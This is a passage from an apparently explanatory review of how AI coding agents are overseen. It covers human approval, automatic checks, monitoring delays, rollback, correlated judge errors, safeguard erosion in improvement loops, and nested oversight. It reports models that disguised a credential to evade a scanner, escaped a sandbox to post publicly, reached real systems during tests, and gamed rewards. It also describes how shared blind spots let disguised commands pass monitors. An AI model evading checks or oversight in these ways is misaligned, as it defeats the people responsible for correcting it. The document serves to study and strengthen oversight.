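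Most of the improvement came from having more information. The gain from the last step may have been due to chance, since its uncertainty range included zero. Better decisions also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds for the last version and 16 for the first. Volunteers refused 14 percent of harmless requests, up from 8 percent.

| Reviewers | What they saw | Bad actions that people blocked | Bad actions that an automatic check caught |
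|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 testers (Anthropic) | One dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% | 89% |
| 34 people outside software (Yan) | A plain description of each action | 59.6% | 100% (all seven) |
| 20 volunteers (Hossain and colleagues) | A short description of the action | 45% | 89.2%, on separate cases |
| 20 volunteers (Hossain and colleagues) | Instructions, history and consequences | 75.8% | 89.2%, on separate cases |

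The automatic check did better in every row. People's results varied far more, probably partly because bad actions were more frequent in some experiments than in others. Half of the requests were bad in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but only one request per session was bad in Anthropic's. Real work is much closer to Anthropic's experiment, so a better request form alone may not bring a tired developer up to 75.8 percent.

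### Automation bias

People also tend to defer to an automated system even when they have evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists documented this tendency, called automation bias, long before coding agents existed. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as policing and welfare. He concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can do this reliably. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from the advice of algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but usually in harmful ways, such as detaining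 people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Explanations can make oversight worse by increasing trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training.

There are exceptions, such as Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation cited by Green found that staff overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, which may take years to check, if they can be checked at all, whereas a developer can often test an agent's work the same day.

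A study of programmers suggests that automatic tests help people catch faulty code only when the tests fail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made the tests fail, but they often missed faults when the tests passed, and remained confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault.

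Green's second objection is that a human reviewer can make a bad system look safe. Officials adopt an algorithm they wouldn't otherwise trust, and when it causes harm, the person who approved the decision gets the blame. A developer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day could be blamed in the same way, whatever the law says about human oversight.

### Which decisions people judge well

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3 percent of single permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user sees it before the work starts, when changing direction is still easy. The user also knows better than anyone what the plan is supposed to achieve. However, people may reject a plan because they dislike its style, so the 39 percent figure shows that they pay attention to plans, but not that they judge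 them correctly.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and side-by-side comparisons of file changes give reviewers the most information, but most products ask them to approve a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative kind of request. In the developer survey, people who inspected such comparisons were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

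People are better than an automatic check at answering questions about their own intentions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. A user could easily clear this up if asked "Did you want to overwrite the project's history?" instead of being shown a command. It would also help to say whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

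Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that some customers do this, including an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand. This seems sensible, because such changes are rare enough to read properly and a mistake could do serious damage. But the August experiment didn't test this kind of review, so it can't show whether careful engineers would catch more dangerous actions than the automatic check. Keeping the check on while the engineer reviews would avoid having to choose between them.

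The nightly edit in the running example is a single line of plain text, closer to a plan than to a command. A programmer who remembers why the company runs the whole test suite might well object to dropping it. None of the gate's 200 tasks could reveal a reason to object. If the loop produced 50 edits a night, though, the programmer would probably start approving them as automatically as the testers did.

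A company can measure whether this is happening. Green argues that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of human oversight works before relying on it. With the vendor's method, a company can collect such evidence by occasionally inserting a fake bad edit that the system will never install and recording whether the reviewer rejects it.

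## When must a check come before the change, and when can it come after?

A check must come first when a change could do permanent harm before a later reviewer could stop it. If harm would build up slowly and the company can restore the old version, it can often install the change and review it afterwards. A blocking check holds an action or update until it is approved or rejected. Later review examines what has already been done, usually from logs. In the running example, the nightly gate is a blocking check, and the engineer who notices three weeks of rising bug reports is doing later review.

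### What half an hour of delay costs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take two actions a minute, and a monitor reviews every action 30 minutes later. The agents will complete 60,000 actions before the first review. If one agent is deleting files it should keep, it can take 60 actions in that time. If all 1,000 agents are following the same faulty instruction, all 60,000 actions may be bad.

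The company can't make every action wait for the monitor, because each agent would then complete about two actions an hour instead of 120. But if only one action in 1,000 has to wait, 1,000 actions take 530 minutes instead of 500, which is 6 percent longer. A slow check can therefore come before the action, provided that something faster picks out the few actions that need it. Updates are easier to delay. The nightly gate can run until morning, so there is little reason to install a new instruction file before the result is in.

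A 30-minute delay before review is realistic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that its monitor covers about 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes.

### How long AI companies take to react

The monitor's delay is only part of the time between an action and its fix. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, count three delays: from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one case they cite, which OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. An instant monitor would have shortened the total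 of nearly three hours by at most 15 minutes.

Anthropic's routine reviews take longer. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. After further automatic filtering, people read about 50, almost always within a week of the agent's work. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which would take reviewers 100 weeks to read at 50 a week. The company could assign more people in an emergency, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

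Later review may also cover only a sample. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a monitor that reads 25 percent of the steps in which a common type of coding agent might do something consequential. If the sampling is random, the monitor has a 25 percent chance of reading a single bad step, and a 94 percent chance of reading at least one if the agent takes ten. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find repeated bad behaviour, but a poor defence against a single disastrous action.

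In the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved one kind of check from after the action to before it. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A new automatic check looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action beforehand is right in this case because restoring an old version at Anthropic would not repair another company's hacked server.

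### Pausing a session partway through

A check that blocks individual actions can miss a plan spread across several. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it.

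OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage because it timed out.

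A monitor like this may let the first bad step through, but it can stop later ones. It suits long tasks in which harm builds up gradually, but it acts too late to prevent a quick deletion.

### When an improvement loop may run without a person

In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, De Wang and Peng Qi of the software company Uniphore propose that a loop be allowed to install a change without a person's approval only if the company running it has kept the old version and measured how good the check is.

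They measure a check's quality, or verifier strength, by comparing its verdicts with those of a more trusted reference on the same work. Let *a* be the number of good items the check accepts, *b* the bad items it accepts, *c* the good items it rejects and *d* the bad items it rejects. Verifier strength, σ, is then the Matthews correlation:

σ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

Perfect agreement scores 1, complete disagreement scores −1, and a check that always returns the same verdict scores 0, even if it is usually right. If 90 of 100 edits are bad, a check that rejects everything is right 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which edits are good.

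In one experiment, a language model judged 80 conversations between an airline's customer-service agent and simulated customers. Its judgments were compared with those of a program that mainly checked whether the airline's database ended up in the correct state. The model accepted 30 of the 38 good conversations and 4 of the 42 bad ones, which gives a strength of 0.70. However, the 80 conversations covered only 20 tasks, and all four of the bad conversations it accepted came from a single task, so the true strength could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. To show that a check accepts at most 5 percent of bad work, a company would need about 59 separate tasks that the agent fails, and the check would have to catch every failure.

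Recoverability describes how well a company can undo a change, and it has three parts:

- **Whether the undo needs a new approval.** If the company kept the old version, it can simply put it back. If it trained a model further and overwrote the old weights, the loop has to generate a new change to reverse the damage, and the check that approved the mistake has to approve the repair.
- **Restoration fidelity.** This is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as they did before the change.
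- **Blast radius.** This is the share of test tasks whose outcome differs while the change is live.

If the company hasn't measured how well the check works, or hasn't kept the old version, the platform doesn't install the change automatically. It records which condition is unmet, so a person can see what is waiting and why. On the platform that Wang and Qi built, edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills can go live without a person's approval. Weight updates need approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the check on them is a language model that could fail unnoticed.

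Wang and Qi argue that neither a good check nor a stored copy can make up for the lack of the other. Even a good check makes mistakes, and without a stored copy those mistakes may be permanent. If the check is useless, the loop would keep replacing versions without making the agent better, even with a stored copy.

The rule's main weakness seems to be that it doesn't limit how far the harm from a bad change can spread. For example, a rollback can't take back refunds that an airline agent has already issued. Wang and Qi say companies must track such effects separately, where the agent's tools act on the outside world.

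### What a rollback restores

To test the rule's assumptions, Wang and Qi first measured how much results vary by chance. When they ran the same airline agent twice, 95 percent of 20 test tasks had the same outcome. After they changed the prompt and then restored the stored copy, the figure was again 95 percent, as expected, because the restored text was identical to the original.

Undoing a change without the stored copy worked less well. The researchers hid the old prompt and had a language model write three replacements. The replacements produced the same outcomes as the original agent 75, 83 and 90 percent of the time, while two runs of the original on the same tasks agreed 98 percent of the time. The gate also rejected all three replacements, so a real company would have been left with the change it wanted to undo. The three were close rewrites of one another, though, and a different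 method might have come closer to matching the original.

Wang and Qi also measured the effects that remain after a rollback. They installed three accepted edits, one at a time, and ran each on 50 tasks. The edits changed the outcomes of 17 percent of tasks, on top of the 8 percent that differed by chance. Across the three tests, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so the average score barely moved. A company that watched only the average could miss that about one customer in six was getting a different result.

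OpenAI could not fully undo its model's entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company had told the model to post its results only internally, on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

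Rollback works much better when the effects stay inside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic found that a model in training, Mythos Preview, had begun to game its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. Anthropic restored a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the training tasks. Checking after the change was enough here because the company had kept the old weights and noticed the problem within days.

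### Checks that fail without an error message

A blocking check offers no protection if it has stopped working and nobody knows. Before Wang and Qi's platform trains a model further, a language model scores the training data for diversity from 0 to 1. The score should fall when most of the examples come from one task. In the deployed setting, the score was 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or five-sixths. It stayed the same when the researchers removed all information about the imbalance.

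The judge ignored imbalance in this way in 9 of the 37 configurations tested. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, and the two larger ones responded to imbalance in the same data. The company had assumed the gate worked because it always returned a score. Replacing the vague instruction with an exact one, to give at most 0.10 if one task supplies more than half the examples, fixed the problem in all 16 settings where that limit applied.

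Wang and Qi recommend two tests that take little effort. In the first, an engineer removes the property that the check is meant to judge and sees whether the score changes, which took Wang and Qi 40 calls to the model. In the second, the engineer confirms that the settings the check relies on have taken effect. Three of Wang and Qi's settings had not, partly because the company's own software dropped a required output format from its requests without reporting it. Engineers need to repeat the first test whenever the model, prompt or request format changes.

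In the running example, an engineer could run the nightly gate on an agent with an empty instruction file. If the agent solved as many of the 200 tasks as it did with the instructions, the gate would measure very little about the file.

A much larger failure occurred at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For eleven months, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have let reviewers find the problem later. Anthropic eventually searched the raw transcripts with another model, and its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in those they read.

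It is less clear how much damage a merely weak check does. Wang and Qi randomly reversed some of the reference's verdicts to create checks of known strength, then used each check to choose among eight versions of the airline agent. The version chosen by a check with strength near 0 had a success rate on new tasks 6.7 percentage points lower than the version a perfect check would have chosen. But the uncertainty range included zero, and the same experiment with a retail agent showed no trend.

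This null result is weak evidence either way, because the version that a perfect check would choose was only 6.9 points better than the average one, so even a random choice couldn't lose much. Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. Their data can't establish how strong a check has to be, so each company would have to set its own minimum.

### How oversight can fail when every part works

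Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Oxford and the AI safety organisation SaferAI, studied AI agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents and applied three methods developed for safety-critical systems such as aircraft:

- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for gaps in a written plan. It found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published record. For example, companies describe filters that limit an agent's commands, but not who keeps the filters' rules up to date.
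- System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls whom. For each command, the analyst asks how it could cause harm by being missing, wrong, mistimed or cut short, and then traces the possible causes.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assumes that every part works normally, and asks how ordinary variations could combine to cause harm.

In one STPA scenario, the safety team orders a halt after the agent has done the damage. The warning may have been stuck in a queue, or the team may have noticed it promptly but taken too long to decide. This can happen even when every component works. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of three delays.

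The FRAM analysis found a similar problem with code review. Companies' monitors generally examine a session after it ends, so a reviewer may merge code into the shared codebase before a warning arrives. Companies could fix this by holding each merge until the monitor has finished, which would turn later review into a blocking check. If the monitor takes 30 minutes, this would delay each merge by half an hour at most.

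A new model can also make a monitor out of date immediately, because the company tuned the monitor to the old model's behaviour. Wang and Qi's rule covers part of this problem by treating a check's strength as unknown after any change to the check's own model or settings. It would make sense to do the same when the company replaces the model being checked.

Another difficulty for human reviewers is that the agent's explanation arrives with its code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer will tend to confirm what the agent says it did instead of judging the code independently. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option. People chose that option 86 percent of the time, though some might have chosen it anyway. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem by withholding the agent's prose from the checking model.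 A human reviewer could read the code and write down a first verdict before opening the explanation.

Other problems develop over months. As agents write more of the tests and documentation, their blind spots can become part of the standard that reviewers use to judge new code. Permission exceptions also accumulate, and engineers delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision may be sensible, but the same pressure to work faster drives them all, so several checks can weaken at once.

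Carlucci and colleagues based their analysis on descriptions of how oversight is supposed to work, and don't estimate how often these failures occur. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the checks. The analysis is most useful as a list of things for a company to measure, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number of permission exceptions still in force.

### Sorting changes by what could go wrong

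These findings suggest three questions about any change. Can the company restore the old state from a stored copy? How soon could any harm become permanent? Has anyone measured how well the check works with the current models and settings?

The second question sets a deadline for later review. The monitor's delay, the wait for a reviewer and the time needed to stop the agent must add up to less than the time until permanent harm. In the OpenAI case, the total was almost three hours. A company that takes that long to react needs a blocking check on anything that could do serious, permanent harm sooner. The table applies the three questions to some typical changes.

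| Change | Can the company undo it? | When could harm become permanent? | Has anyone measured the check? | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganising an agent's notes | Yes, from a stored copy | After weeks | Yes | Automatic gate before, a person's review of a sample after |
| Editing a coding agent's instructions | The file, but not code already released | At the next software release | Only for some kinds of bug | Automatic gate before installation, a person's review before the release |
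| Deleting live data or publishing code | No | Within seconds | Yes | Automatic check before, plus a person if the stakes are high |
| Installing new weights, with the old ones stored | The weights, but not answers already given | Soon after customers start using them | No | A person's approval before |
| Overwriting the only copy of the old weights | No | Immediately | Yes or no | Store a copy first, or require a person's approval |

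The running example's edit about tests belongs in the second row. The company can restore the old file at any time, but the gate can't detect the bugs that the edit lets through. If the company releases its software every Friday, a programmer who reviews the week's edits and the resulting code on Thursday can still prevent harm to customers.

Companies can often create such a gap by delaying the step they can't undo. They can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, for example, or keep deleted files for 30 days before erasing them. This gives a slow reviewer time to act before the harm is permanent, while the agent keeps working. The delay only helps if the reviewer finishes in time, so a team that can read 50 transcripts a week should not count on a ten-minute delay.

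## Do several checks protect better than one?

Several checks protect better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three checks review every action of the coding agent in the running example. Each misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and blocks 5 percent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. The combined error rates depend on how many objections it takes to block an action:

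| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three can veto | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 27% | 0.01% |

When any check can veto, a dangerous action gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a harmless action must pass all three checks, which happens only about 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). When two checks must object to block an action, a dangerous one gets through if at least two miss it. This happens 2.8 percent of the time, made up of 2.7 percent for exactly two misses (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and 0.1 percent for three.

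The two-of-three rule misses fewer dangerous actions and blocks fewer harmless ones than a single check. Letting any one check veto an action catches even more dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. Among 10,000 actions with 10 dangerous ones, it would block about 1,425 harmless actions, compared with 72 under the two-of-three rule. Over 100 such batches, it would miss one dangerous action, while the two-of-three rule would miss 28. A company could reserve the stricter rule for actions it can't undo.

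### Shared blind spots

Engineers call several layers of protection "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which, if the layers fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times.

The figures in the table depend on the same assumption. Suppose instead that all three checks use the same language model, which doesn't recognise one way of disguising a command, and that 5 percent of dangerous actions use this disguise. All three checks miss these actions. If each also misses 5.3 percent of the rest, its overall miss rate is still 10 percent. But even when any check can veto, the three together now miss 5 percent of dangerous actions, 50 times as many as before. Ten more checks with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5 percent. The company can't discover this by testing each check separately, because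 each one still misses 10 percent.

Researchers measure the overlap with the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two checks' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The votes of *n* checks with an average correlation of ρ carry roughly as much information as this many independent votes:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, no number of checks is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

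### How many independent votes a panel of models casts

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave pairs of sentences to nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas less than one such case would have been expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

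The majority vote was correct on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. A majority of equally accurate but independent models would have reached about 94 percent. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11 percent of this gap, even with access to the right answers. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But sentence difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the gap in Kohli's main analysis.

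In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that checks product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Votes | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
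| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the table come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. This fits an earlier finding in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

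The evidence on whether to choose models from different families is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that models from one family may share blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). But in the main dataset of *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three models from Google (0.40). A leading model and a small one were much less correlated (0.07).

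But independence doesn't always make up for lower accuracy. On that dataset, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel of 11. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the leading models were less accurate and the mixed panel did better, by 71.3 to 68.0 percent.

Shared errors also matter for gates that use statistical tests. If ten models each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, the gate has 1,000 votes but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. In the worst of four categories, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79 percent of samples, compared with 52 percent for a test that counted each pair once. A gate should therefore count each task once, however many models judge it.

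A company can measure the overlap by running all its checks on the same known bad actions and counting those that every check misses. If three checks are independent and each misses 10 percent, about one action in 1,000 should get past all three. With the disguised command, about 50 in 1,000 would.

A weak check adds little to a stronger one, even when the two have few blind spots in common. In Anthropic's August experiment, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the human tester and auto mode. If their misses had been independent, about 100 would have got past both, so the two shared few blind spots. But the testers blocked so few commands that they added almost nothing to auto mode's catches.

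### How a loop can lose its spare safeguards

Even if a company starts with several good safeguards, an improvement loop may remove them one by one. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, ran 411 loops to find out when a gate allows this. In their main experiment, an agent does errands in apps such as Gmail and Amazon, using notes that contain login details. In some tasks, which serve as traps, the notes contain another person's details. Four safeguards in the agent's harness overlap:

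- AUTH labels each note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY tells the agent to use login details from a note only if they match the requester's own.
- PROFILE tells it to check, after logging in, whose account it has opened.
- CAUTION forbids it to use anyone else's details or account.

So and colleagues measured how often the agent misused an account under each of the 16 combinations of safeguards. With no safeguards, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misused an account in 69 percent of trap tasks. With all four it never did, and AUTH or VERIFY alone kept the rate below 1 percent. The researchers called a harness protected if the rate was at most 5 percent, and defined its margin as the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected. The original harness had a margin of 2, because a loop would have to delete both AUTH and VERIFY.

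In 393 of the loops, the proposer suggested deleting one safeguard in each round. The other 18 let a model rewrite the text freely. The ten gate rules for accepting changes ranged from a greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the score, to one that ran 120 tests for harm.

If the harness still has AUTH, deleting VERIFY has almost no visible effect. Deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm in only 1.6 percent of trap tasks, compared with 42.2 percent for deletions that left it unprotected. About four of the 40 tasks in each round were traps, so a gate that checked for new harm would detect the loss of a spare safeguard about 6 percent of the time. Whether the gate accepts the deletion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agent completes more tasks. The researchers call such a deletion masked, because the remaining safeguards hide its effect.

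### Chance deletions and profitable ones

In the account experiment, the safeguards had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, so the scores rose or fell mostly by chance. The greedy gate accepted 48 percent of the proposed deletions, and five of its six loops ended up unprotected, including four with no safeguards left. A gate that required a statistically significant gain accepted 4 percent, and all six of its loops stayed protected.

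The significance gate provides that protection by rejecting nearly everything. It accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8 percent of the time, while the greedy gate accepted it 96 percent of the time. Because even rare mistakes add up over many rounds, So and colleagues project a 19 percent chance that a loop with the significance gate would be unprotected after 64 rounds, and a 77 percent chance after 200.

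A significance test doesn't help when removing a safeguard really raises the score. In a second environment, the agent clears out old entries in a simulated computer service and must not delete any that are still in use. One safeguard, CONFIRM, tells it to ask an entry's owner first. When the agent had only three steps per task, it completed 30 percent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100 percent with none. The significance gate correctly detected that removing safeguards made the agent more productive, and 7 of its 12 loops with DeepSeek ended up unprotected.

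### Why a larger test can remove more safeguards

A larger test can make this worse, because it lets the gate detect smaller gains. So and colleagues gave the agent a fourth step, so that the safeguards would not stop it from completing tasks. They then made owners fail to answer in some tasks, which let them control how often CONFIRM prevented the agent from finishing. When it did so in 15 percent of ordinary tasks, all six harnesses stayed protected under the significance gate with 20 tasks per round, but none did with 40.

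The gate's test treats each task that only one version solves as a coin toss. With 20 tasks, a harness without CONFIRM solves about three more than one with it. The chance of three wins in a row by luck is 12.5 percent, which is too high to pass a test at the 5 percent level. With 40 tasks there are about six wins, and the chance falls to 1.6 percent, so the gate accepts the deletion of CONFIRM.

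With 120 tasks, the gate accepted the deletion of CONFIRM in five of six harnesses when CONFIRM caused only 3 percent of tasks to fail, and in five of six when it caused 8 percent to fail. With 40 tasks, it accepted no deletions at 3 percent and one at 8 percent. The 120-task result is less certain because the researchers drew the tasks from a pool of 60, so many were repeated. If the gate had counted each task only once, it would have rejected four of the ten deletions it accepted.

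Smaller tests are a poor remedy because they also prevent the gate from detecting useful changes. The problem arises because the score includes a safeguard's drawbacks but hardly any of its benefits.

### What happens when the model changes

The loss of spare safeguards may become visible only when a company runs the same harness with a different model, such as a cheaper one. In one loop, the gate checked every trap task in its batches for new harm and still accepted three deletions. The final harness led to misuse in 2.5 percent of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5 percent with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

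So and colleagues also took all the final harnesses that still protected against misuse with DeepSeek and ran them with Qwen3-30B. Harnesses from the significance gate then led to misuse in 0.4 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent for those from gates without a significance test. AUTH and VERIFY were interchangeable with DeepSeek, but protection with Qwen3-30B depended mainly on AUTH. Misuse occurred in 2 of 200 runs when harnesses kept AUTH and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 without AUTH.

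With two stronger models, the gap between the two groups was just 2.5 percentage points. Few companies would choose Qwen3-30B for this work, because it completed only about 5 percent of ordinary tasks in this environment. The danger in practice is probably smaller than the 30 percent figure suggests, but a company would have to test the harness with its new model to find out.

In the running example, the instruction file might tell the agent to run the whole test suite and to ask a programmer before changing shared code. If either rule alone prevents most bugs that spread between files, the proposer can delete one without visible harm. The company might then switch to a cheaper model that tends to ignore the remaining rule.

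A loop can also weaken a safeguard without deleting it. When So and colleagues let the proposer rewrite text freely, the gates accepted ten edits to safety text, and seven of them relaxed a check. The team also ran GEPA, a widely available program for optimising prompts, three times. It left every rule about login details unchanged, but in two runs it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules with these notes, but Qwen3-30B misused accounts in 2 of 40 runs with one version and 5 of 40 with the other. It misused none in 80 runs with the original harness.

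### Testing what would happen if a safeguard failed

One remedy, which So and colleagues call a margin-aware gate, is to test each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time and accept it only if it stays protected every time. The table compares this gate with four other gates in the account experiment, with six loops for each.

| Gate | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin (2 at the start) | Misuse with the weaker model |
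|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Higher score, and no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Higher score, and 120 test runs for harm | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Higher score, and margin-aware | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Statistically significant gain | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The gate with 120 test runs kept every harness safe with the original model, but five of its six loops ended with a margin of 1. With a similar number of test runs, the margin-aware gate did much better after the change of model. In the three-step environment, it kept every harness protected, but its harnesses' completion rate on ordinary tasks was 35 percentage points lower than that of the greedy gate's harnesses. It also tests whether safeguards work at all, so it may miss a gradual weakening of their wording, and in all three loops with free rewriting it let the proposer weaken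 VERIFY.

A simpler remedy is to prevent the loop from editing the safety text, much as designers put the evaluator in a protected layer. In four loops with free rewriting, misuse then occurred in only 1.9 percent of runs with the weaker model, and the agents completed more ordinary tasks than under any other gate. In the three-step environment, freezing CONFIRM alone kept all six harnesses protected, with a loss of only 5 percentage points. The company has to know which text to freeze, though. One loop left the frozen rules alone but added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

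### How well the predictions held

So and colleagues registered 177 predictions in advance: 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Their main claims rest on 14 tests, and seven of these turned out as predicted. In three others the effect went in the predicted direction but was too small, in two it was larger than predicted, and in two a gate that checked for harm did worse than predicted.

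None of these failures reverses a main claim, and the predictions about batch size all held. But the researchers explained the chance deletions only after an earlier prediction had failed, so their explanation needs a new test. The study is good evidence about which deletions a gate will accept, but most of its loops proposed deleting a safeguard in every round. A real proposer would rarely do that, so the study can't show how often deployed systems lose safeguards this way.

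### Chains of AI overseers

Checks can also form a chain, which researchers call nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one. Each added link is another step that has to work, whereas an added veto gives a company another chance to stop a dangerous action.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated when extra steps are worthwhile. They treated each step as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it, and rated both sides with Elo points, as in chess. If the evader's rating is *D* points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with this probability:

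1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Suppose the model at the end of the chain is 400 points more capable than the trusted model at the start, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both overseeing and evading. In some games overseeing is easier, so an overseer has an advantage over an equally capable evader. If that advantage is 400 points, it cancels the evader's greater ability, and the trusted model succeeds half the time when it oversees the final model directly. With a third model halfway between them in capability, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76 percent of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain succeeds 58 percent of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

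| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 56% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52% | 1.7% |

More steps therefore help only if overseeing is the easier side of the game, and only up to a point. When neither side has an advantage, a single step is best, though it rarely succeeds.

To estimate real values, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another. They then calculated the chance that oversight with the best number of steps would succeed on a model 400 points stronger.

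| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
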